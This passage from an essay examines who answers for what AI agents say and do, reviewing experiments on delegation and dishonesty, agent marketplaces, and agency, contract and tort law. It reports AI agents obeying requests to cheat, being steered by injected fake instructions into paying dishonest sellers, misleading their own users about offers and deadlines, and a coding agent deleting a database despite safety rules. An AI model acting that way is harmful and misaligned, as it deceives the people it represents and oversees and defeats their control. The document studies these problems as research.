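A vague instruction lets Ana disown whatever her agent adds, though she may not have thought of this when she typed five words about her van. Experiments can test whether people use machines to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves, whether speakers take more care when someone may complain, as Nickel claims, and whether listeners trust or blame people differently once they know that AI chose the words. They can't settle whether an assurance is a different kind of reason from evidence. If Ben trusts a message more because Ana stands behind it, Moran can say that she gave him her word and a reductionist can say that he has better evidence.

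### Cheating by instruction

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test in which people report dice rolls for money. Each participant saw ten rolls, reported a number for each, and earned that number of US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

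In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. Köbis and colleagues gave those who used the program one of three ways to instruct it. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, so to cheat they had to tell the program, for example, to report a 2 as a 6. Others chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was accurate, another was sometimes too high, and the third contained only sixes. The last group set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and the program worked out which rolls to change.

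| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the program. About half of those who had the choice used it, and their honesty followed almost exactly the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns the dial towards profit can benefit from false reports without specifying any of them. Ana would be doing something similar if she hoped that the instruction "be helpful" would lead her agent to make the van sound better than it is.

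The 15% figure probably makes people look worse than they are. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, and someone who chose the setting next to it counted as a partial cheat. The choice of settings may also have suggested that some exaggeration was normal. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

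Honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Someone who writes a rule that reports a 2 as a 6 can't deny intending to cheat, so deniability can't explain the whole effect. Handing over the task may itself make cheating easier.

The experiment is a poor test of Nickel's claim about complaints, because no listener relied on the reports or could object to them. Even so, nearly everyone who reported in person was honest. The results suggest that people behave worse when they feel less like the author of a lie, but they don't show how much better people would behave if someone like Ben could complain to them.

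### Agents that refuse

The third study is closer to Ana's case, because she gave her instruction in plain English. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people wrote rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%, perhaps because they noticed hints that the writers didn't admit to. Even 40% is far below the share who cheated with the dial, so people seem less tempted to cheat when they give instructions in plain language.

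Köbis and colleagues found no evidence in this study that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. They did find a small difference when 695 people reported income they had earned by sorting numbers. The Red Cross received 35% of whatever they declared. On average, participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of the income and a machine to declare 82.9%.

Human and machine agents differed much more. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the dice instructions and 869 to carry out the tax instructions, and gave the same instructions to language models. They didn't tell either kind of agent whether the principal had written for a human or a machine. People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although in the dice task they earned five cents for each report that matched the principal's wishes. The models obeyed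 about 95% of such instructions in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

This supports the earlier point that Ana loses a possible check on her dishonesty when she replaces Rosa, the broker, with an AI agent. But the human agents gave up at most 50 cents by refusing. A broker who might lose her commission, or an employee who might lose his job, has a stronger reason to obey.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. In the dice task, three of the four models still mostly cheated when the researchers added a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best, but only when it came at the end of the principal's own instructions. A principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it there.

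Principals may also look for agents that won't refuse. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing each agent's past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If sellers choose the same way, a developer that trains its agents to be honest may lose customers to one that doesn't.

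It might help to have principals promise to be honest first. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that people cheat less after taking an oath to be honest, but that commitment to another individual makes no difference. The second result seems to be evidence against the idea that Ana will be more careful because she owes something to Ben in particular, but a commitment to Ben might affect her quite differently because he would be the victim of her lie. In the task that researchers commonly use to study such commitment, two people report dice rolls in turn and both earn money if their reports match, so each depends on the other as a possible accomplice.

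### Learning that AI wrote the message

Much of the research on listeners concerns people who use AI to help them write, not agents that answer alone. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had people talk through a messaging app, with or without AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, people held the AI partly responsible and blamed their human partner less.

Someone who approves a suggested reply is still responsible for it, but the experiment suggests that listeners may blame her less. If Ben learned that software had drafted the sentence about the belt, he might blame the software for the mistake, even though Ana had read the sentence and pressed send.

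In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher (2023) found that people thought a workplace apology was less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when they knew that AI had helped with it. We would expect this if an apology depends on the person who makes it. But an employee writing in her second language may need the help most, and she would face the same suspicion even if she meant every word.

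Schilke and Reimann (2025) found a more general loss of trust in *The transparency dilemma*, which reports 13 experiments. People who disclosed that they had used AI for a task were trusted less than people who said nothing about it. Trust fell even further when someone else revealed their AI use. A seller who cares only about making a sale therefore has a reason to hide her agent if she thinks buyers won't find out. This is bad for Ben, who needs to know where the claim about the belt came from.

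AI can reduce both blame and trust because they are separate judgments. Ben might think that Ana didn't mean to mislead him and still decide not to rely on her next message. None of these studies settles how he would judge a seller who had never seen the message. Researchers could test this by adapting Turri's story about a bad investment tip so that Sally's agent assures Jeff the investment is good, and then asking people whether Jeff can blame Sally.

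### Worse deals that nobody notices

The person an agent represents can also lose out. Anthropic ran its market among 69 employees in four versions, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which model they had.

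The stronger model, Opus, got better terms. In the mixed versions, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

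Participants did not seem to notice a difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also asked them to rank everything they had bought and sold in each version. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

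These people could compare four sets of results, whereas a real seller sees only one. Still, someone could reasonably prefer a worse price if it came with a book she really wanted. A few dollars on an old lamp are also easy to overlook, but the same proportional loss on Ana's $6,000 van would be about $800, which she might well notice if she knew what similar vans sold for.

Participants' instructions to their agents had little effect on prices. Some asked for hard bargaining, but this made no significant difference once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that another study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed. But if the model usually matters more than the instructions, a person may be bound by terms that reflect her choice of software more than her decisions about the sale.

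Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared these rankings with the agent's guesses. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as the employee did 61% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, although random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

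The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented. Ana's agent had the same problem, and better bargaining would not have solved it.

### First offers and false awards

*Magentic Marketplace*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulated market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for meals or building work, and in the larger version 100 customers could choose among 300 businesses. These agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever waited for the third.

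This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for speed rather than quality. When agents got 100 businesses in their search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Some businesses also listed awards they hadn't won, invented reviews, or included text that looked like an official instruction to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller models with publicly available weights were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

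Here the agent is in Ben's position, relying on what a seller says. If Ben also used an agent, Ana's software could send it the claim about the belt, and Ben's agent could pay before either person had read the claim. The customers in this market were entries in a data set, so Bansal and colleagues can show how an agent might accept poor terms, but not whether a real customer would notice or complain. Newer models may also be harder to deceive.

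People can also get better terms from agents than they would from one another. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people exploited models just by persisting, and models gave way on trades when a human would have held out. Ben might get Ana's agent to promise him the van until Friday by asking four times. It would then be less clear that Ana had to keep the promise, although asking repeatedly is much less objectionable than lying to the agent about what she had agreed to.

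### Keeping the principal involved

One remedy is for Ana to take part in the conversation, which people seem to want. In both the dice and the tax studies, 74% of participants who had tried giving instructions to agents said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor suggested offers, a coach commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate traded for the player. All three used the same model, and players could always ignore the help.

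While 44% of players liked the advisor best, only 19% chose the delegate. Yet groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's offers were better than the players' own in every version, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored those offers. Even people who traded by hand gained 21.6% more when others used a delegate, because the delegates proposed trades that suited both sides.

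So having a person approve every offer can lose value, and some of that loss may fall on the other side. But this loss counts only the value of the chips. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) observes that people seem to trade according to unwritten rules of fairness, and a player who turns down a profitable trade because it seems unfair may not regard this as a loss. The chips also had no hidden defects, and accepted trades went through at once, so a player could not learn days later that someone else had taken the chip.

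A user's involvement may even make an agent treat the other side worse. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, 2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations using eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some, an agent received a written description of what its user wanted and bargained alone. In others, it could consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's approval for the final deal. Another language model played the user.

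With a user present, agents won 13.7% higher payouts on average, though the gain was only 1.4% in the sale of a used car. They also misled the other side, or pressed it with false urgency or terms outside the deal, about twice as often. One threatened to turn to other buyers when there were none. Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games. One told its user that a $48 offer was $52, and another told its user that it would close the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit.

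This behaviour didn't bring better deals. It continued when the user sent only messages such as "I'll leave it to you", but the higher payouts then disappeared. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun gave it much the same reply.

The agents may have been reacting to something other than supervision itself. An agent with a user had to ask what she wanted, while an agent without one had a full description from the start, so the agent with a user may have had more missing details to fill in. It also had to keep track of two conversations, though Pan and colleagues found that the length of the conversation didn't explain the difference. Either way, Ana can't protect Ben just by being available. The users in the experiment never saw what their agents told the other side, so they couldn't have corrected it. To catch the false claim about the belt, Ana would have to read the agent's messages to Ben,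 not just its reports to her.

### Going through with the deal

The employees in Anthropic's market went through with their agents' deals. One man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and the day out with a colleague's dog went ahead too. People can evidently carry out an agent's agreement even when they never approved it and might not have made it themselves.

The participants had unusually good reasons to go through with the exchanges. Anthropic had told them in advance that the exchanges would be real and had given each of them $100 to trade with. They worked for the same company, so anyone who backed out might have had to explain it to a colleague. And because half the items sold for $12 or less, few people had much to gain by backing out.

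Ana will probably never meet Ben again, and the buyer who turns up on Thursday may offer her several hundred dollars more. An experiment closer to her situation would give sellers a better offer after either they or their agents had promised the item to someone else. Some of the buyers would know the seller's name. The researchers could count how many sellers in each group kept the promise, and how many of those who broke it wrote to the buyer first.

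## Whom does the law bind to what an AI agent says?

Ana may not feel bound by a promise her agent made, but a court could still make her pay for breaking it. To decide when one person's words bind another, judges mainly use the law of agency, which covers brokers, employees and others who act for a principal. Some of its rules work just as well when an AI agent speaks, but others depend on the agent being a person who has beliefs and can be sued.

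### How a broker binds her client

Suppose Rosa, the broker, agrees to sell Ben the van for $6,000. Ana must go through with the sale if Rosa had actual authority to agree to it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that US courts often follow, bases actual authority on the agent's beliefs. Rosa had it if she reasonably believed, from what Ana had told or shown her, that Ana wanted her to make this deal. Ana did not have to mention Ben or the exact price.

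Now suppose Ana had privately told Rosa to accept nothing below $6,500. Rosa then lacks actual authority to accept less, but she may have apparent authority, which depends on what Ben believes. He must reasonably believe that Rosa can make the deal, and his belief must come from something Ana did, such as introducing Rosa as her broker. Ana can't hold him to a limit he had no way of knowing about. On Ludwig's account of spokespeople, by contrast, what a principal may disavow depends largely on what she meant to convey.

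Apparent authority covers only what a sensible buyer would expect. If Rosa offered the van for $60, Ben should check with Ana. Rosa also can't create the authority by herself. If a stranger tells Ben that she is Ana's broker, and Ana has done nothing to suggest it, the stranger's promises don't bind Ana.

Even then, Ana can ratify the deal, which means adopting it afterwards as if she had authorised it from the start. She might do this by telling Ben so, or by keeping his deposit once she knows what it was for. She can't ratify a deal without knowing the important facts about it. She also can't ratify only the parts she likes, so if she keeps the deposit, she has to sell him the van.

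If Ana refuses and Rosa had no power to bind her, Ben can claim against Rosa. Anyone who makes a contract in another person's name implicitly guarantees that she has the power to do so. English judges established this in *Collen v Wright* (1857), after a land agent leased out a farm without the owner's authority. If similar vans cost $7,000, Rosa could owe Ben $1,000, even if she honestly believed that Ana had agreed.

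These rules decide who has to honour a contract. A listener can also sue for negligent misrepresentation if a speaker who owed him reasonable care carelessly misled him with a false statement. If Rosa told Ben about a new belt without checking, he might be able to sue her, and also Ana if Rosa was doing the job Ana gave her.

### What drops out when the agent is software

The Restatement's official commentary says that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect courts to approach AI agents similarly. They think judges are unlikely to treat an agent as an independent legal actor, and will ask whether the person or company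 that deployed it authorised what it did.

| Legal tool | If Rosa speaks for Ana | If an AI agent speaks for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Depends on what Rosa reasonably believes Ana wants | Doesn't strictly apply, though a court can ask what Ana set the agent up to do |
| Apparent authority | Depends on what Ben reasonably believes because of Ana | Can apply by analogy, because it depends on Ben's beliefs and Ana's conduct |
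| Ratification | Ana can adopt Rosa's deal | Ana can adopt the agent's deal, or simply make the same deal herself |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Ben may have a claim against Rosa, Ana or both | Ben needs a person or company that was careless |
| Guarantee of authority | Rosa pays if she had no power to bind Ana | Disappears, because nobody gave the guarantee |

Losing the guarantee matters most when Ana has a good defence. If Rosa had made the deal, Ben could claim against either Ana or Rosa, depending on whether Rosa had authority. If an AI agent made it and a court decides that the deal doesn't bind Ana, he may have no claim against anyone.

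The company that supplies the agent could sometimes be liable. PYMNTS describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let the claims go ahead on the theory that the screening tool had functioned as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday might be liable. But Workday's tool did part of the employers' hiring, whereas the company that built Ana's agent may only have sold her a general-purpose tool. That company also never told Ben that it had Ana's permission to sell a van.

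Courts may not need agency law. In deciding whether someone has made a contract, they generally ask how a reasonable person would understand her words and conduct, whatever she privately intended. This is much closer to Atiyah's view of promising than to Owens's. If Ana sets up an account to answer buyers and it sends Ben an offer, a court could treat the offer as hers, like a price on a sign in the van's window.

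### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement treats the chatbot as part of a website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, considered a complaint from Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022. On the day she died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

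Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary price and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the advice, since employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

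Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it said was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It was negligent in saying it.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost something as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was providing a service to a consumer. He held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

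Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot could assert anything or had authority to speak for the airline, because the carelessness was Air Canada's own. Moffatt won because of a careless statement rather than a broken promise, but the award was still worth about as much as the discount the chatbot had described.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. In a post to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, referring to its contract terms without producing them and offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Another company with better evidence and carefully worded terms might do better.

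### Google's own statements

A more senior court has since gone further, in a case where the false statements harmed someone other than the reader. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court ruled on 28 May against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. In January, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies and stated that the publisher trapped customers in subscriptions.

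Under German law, the operator of an ordinary search engine generally has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't check every page on the internet. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its overviews, since they summarise other people's pages, but the court held that the summaries were Google's own statements. Google's AI had evaluated the search results and arranged them in its own words. It had also added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the other companies. Google could have found these errors by comparing the overview with its sources.

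The court also considered what would happen if Google were not responsible. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody they could stop. This is very close to Sparrow and Flenady's testimony gap, and the court avoided it by assigning the words to the company that offered the AI and controlled its algorithms.

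At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview by following its links. The court gave three answers. First, a speaker is usually liable for a false statement even if the audience could discover the truth by further research, much as a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page corrected on an inside page. Second, the overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. Third, if everyone had to check every overview, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

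The second answer allows that a prominent warning next to the text could help the seller, but the first and third suggest that it might not help much. A seller who advertises an agent as a quick way to get answers can't easily tell buyers afterwards that they should have ignored what it said.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the court's theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood itself. The court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person had formed it as a conviction. So the overview was Google's statement even though nobody believed it, much like the announcement by Ludwig's chess club that none of its members believed.

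The ruling is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. It awards no damages, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was set to appeal. The injunction protects the publishers but not the people who read the overview. A reader who believed the overview and cancelled a book order would need a separate claim, perhaps one like Moffatt's.

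### Ferguson on tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also wants companies to answer for their agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised describing AI agents as if they were people, which he thinks helps shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes his argument that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson wants to enforce existing law before anyone writes new law for AI.

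His argument is strongest when an agent follows instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports Ferguson as saying that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the records later showed it had done what it was told. Ana's agent is different because nobody told it to mention a belt.

Brinsa describes a similar difficulty at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent there deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, despite explicit safety rules. The agent had found a digital key that allowed the deletion, and the system did not require a person to confirm it. Brinsa argues that people remain responsible because they gave the agent this access. This reasoning fits Ana's case better than Ferguson's does, because she let her agent write to buyers unchecked.

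Ferguson's remarks describe how he intends to enforce the law, and Brinsa notes that no statute or court ruling yet supports them. Other officials and scholars are less confident about existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts warn US law may not cover rogue agents. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who said that hacking laws are hard to extend to agents because those laws require a person to access a computer intentionally.

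Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, PYMNTS reports. If Ana lived in California, she couldn't blame her agent as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot. But Ben would still have to show that she owed him something and had failed to provide it.

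### Contracts that machines make

Lawmakers dealt with automated contracts long before chatbots became common. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, a person can make a contract with such a program, and two programs can make a contract for their users even if no person knows what the programs agreed to.

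The act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and count its actions as those of the person using it. They also say that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to interpret the definition if that happens. The act applies to individuals as well as businesses. In the comments' example, Alice sells Bob her car for $2,000 through an internet auction site, and the act fully applies. It seems to cover Ana's van too.

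The act doesn't specify which promises a court should enforce, or what happens when the program agrees to something its user never wanted. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the second problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under this rule, the agent's messages about the sale are attributed to Ana, not to the company that trained the model.

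The model law also offers a protection for users whose systems do something unexpected. The other party can't rely on the action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If Ben talked the agent into selling the van for $60, Ana could refuse, because he should have realised that she would never expect such a price. She could also refuse if he had lied to the agent about what she had agreed to in order to get it to hold the van. But he had no reason to think that an ordinary hold until Friday would surprise her, so she would have to accept it as hers. This seems a fair division of the risk, because it protects Ben from Ana's private intentions without letting him exploit an obvious mistake. But a model law has no force until a country enacts it.

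### Whose knowledge counts?

The second of these conditions depends on what a person knew, so it can be hard to apply when machines trade with each other. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange with almost no current orders. B2C2's program switched to a fallback price that its programmer had set for such occasions, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

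Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a person can escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. But the trades were automatic on both sides, and nobody at B2C2 knew what was happening at the time. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the program until it made the trades. He hadn't set the fallback price in the belief that someone would one day accept it by mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on discovering the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

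The majority could focus on the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same result. Ana's agent may answer the same question differently on different days. She didn't program it, and the engineers who programmed it know nothing about her van. I think Lord Mance's approach suits such agents better, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have realised and doesn't have to find anyone who knew.

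Fraud is harder to handle this way, because it requires someone who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Suppose Ana knows that the belt is old but doesn't know that her agent is telling buyers it's new. English judges considered a similar case with a human agent in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The seller of a bungalow knew that it had structural problems, but his estate agent didn't, and gave the buyers a favourable account of it. The judges refused to add the seller's knowledge to the agent's statement and call the result fraud.

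So principals could escape a charge of lying in this way long before AI agents existed. A seller who deliberately keeps her agent ignorant so that the agent will mislead people commits fraud, but a buyer would find that very hard to prove. Proving it might be even harder with an AI agent, because the agent can mislead people without anyone having planned it.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

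If Ben lived in the European Union, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would normally require the company behind the agent to make sure he knew he was dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides its obligations between the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them.

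| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Providers | Design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI |
| Providers | Add machine-readable marks to content that AI has generated or altered (since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August) |
| Deployers | Tell people about deepfakes, and about AI-generated text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed |
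| Deployers | Tell people when a system tries to recognise their emotions or to categorise them by biometric data |

The Commission has also written detailed guidelines. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duties themselves don't depend on that adoption.

The duty that matters to Ben falls on the provider, not on Ana, and the act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers. A provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is obvious, but it is hardly obvious when an agent writes in Ana's name from her account. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026), but none of this money would go to Ben. The Munich court observed that the act itself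 only lets a person in his position complain to the supervising authority, in addition to any claims he has under other laws.

A notice that he is talking to an AI would help Ben decide how far to trust it, but he still wouldn't know who had set it to work or what she had allowed it to promise. The notice might also weaken a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that Ben relied on the statement reasonably. Ana could argue that he shouldn't have relied on a message he knew came from software. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google, but a judge might be more sympathetic to a private seller who has never claimed that her agent is accurate.

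### What could Ben claim from Ana?

Ben's claim over the broken promise would face a problem even if no AI were involved. In the English case *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), Dodds offered to sell Dickinson a house for £800 and wrote that the offer would stay open until 9 a.m. on Friday. On Thursday he agreed to sell the house to someone else. The Court of Appeal held that Dodds had been free to do so, because Dickinson had given him nothing in return for keeping the offer open.

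Ben hadn't paid Ana to hold the van either, so an English court would probably reject his claim even if she had typed the promise herself. A deposit would have changed this. In the US, a court can sometimes enforce a promise because the other person predictably relied on it, and Ben did stop looking at other vans. In Germany, someone who makes an offer with a time limit is generally bound to it until the time runs out. So whether Ben gets the extra $1,000 a similar van would cost may depend more on where he lives, or whether he left a deposit, than on whether software made the promise.

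His claim over the belt is simpler but smaller. He didn't buy the van, so he could ask for little more than his $80 train fare. He would have to show that Ana owed him a duty of care. Rivers based Air Canada's duty on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and Ana is not in business. American courts that follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* use a wider rule. It also covers people who give false information in a transaction they stand to profit from, which would include a private seller.

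Ben would also have to show that Ana was careless. Her five-word instruction looks careless to anyone who knows how often some models guess, but a judge might not expect an ordinary seller to know this. An airline can test its chatbot on thousands of questions before customers use it, while Ana had no practical way to test hers. Nearly all the decided cases concern companies, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat her.

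Ben would be in a much stronger legal position if he had bought the van. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the US, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the deal. This applies to private sellers as well as dealers, even if they did not intend to guarantee anything. Ben could claim the difference in value between a van with a new belt and the one he got, without showing that Ana was careless. Owens would say that she had guaranteed nothing, so the law here is stricter than his view of morality. Ana could still argue that the agent, not she, made the statement, but the comments on the electronic transactions act suggest that she would lose.

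Ana's position would also get worse if she read the message and did nothing. Someone who discovers that she has misled a buyer generally has to correct the mistake before he acts on it, and knowingly letting him rely on a false statement can amount to fraud. Ana would then be dishonest herself, whether or not the agent could be.

Ben might prefer to sue the company that supplied the agent, because it has more money than Ana. He would have to show that the agent was defective or that the company had failed to warn people about the agent's limits. The company's terms with Ana probably say that she is responsible for checking the agent's output. But PYMNTS reports the law firm's view that such contracts between businesses and their suppliers don't bind consumers. The same should hold for Ben, who never agreed to the terms.

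### What a judgment would give Ben

If Ben won, he would have a named defendant, Ana, and an order that she pay him. That is often most of what a disappointed buyer wants. The order would also give Ana a reason to be more careful next time, which is what matters to Nickel.

Ben might still never learn why the agent mentioned a new belt. Air Canada lost its case and had to pay, but it did not explain how its chatbot worked and was not required to. In larger lawsuits each side can demand documents from the other, but this would cost far more than Ben has lost. A court can order Ana to compensate Ben for what she let her agent tell him, but it can't afterwards make the agent's invented sentence a sincere statement of what she believed.

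A more ordinary obstacle is the time and money it takes to go to court. Moffatt waited 15 months from the flights to the decision and paid C$125 in fees, more than Ben spent on his train. The airline had to refund the fees, but Moffatt had to risk them first. The Munich publishers first had a lawyer write to Google, which replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They had a business to protect, so they had reason to continue. With only $80 at stake, Ben would probably give up. To file a claim, he would need Ana's full name and address, and he may have only the name on her marketplace account.

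## How can an agent be built so that someone answers for its words?

Even before anything went wrong with the sale, Ben didn't know Ana's full name, what she had allowed her agent to do, or which of its statements she would stand behind. Ana had never decided most of this herself. The marketplace could have settled much of it before the agent sent its first message. The table lists the main measures the marketplace could take and what each would help restore to Ben.

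| Measure | What it helps to restore |
|---|---|
| Name the agent and its principal | Someone to question, blame or sue |
| Show what the agent has authority to do | A promise that binds Ana, and a limit on what she can disown |
| Handle reports, opinions and promises separately | Knowledge of which sentences commit Ana |
| Get Ana's approval above a set level | Her own sincerity and care in the statements that matter most |
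| Attach a source to each factual claim | Reasons that Ben can check |
| Keep a record that both sides can see | Proof of what the agent told him, and prompt warnings |
| Provide a route to a person | Corrections, apologies and amends |
| Require a deposit or insurance | Compensation |

### Who is behind the agent?

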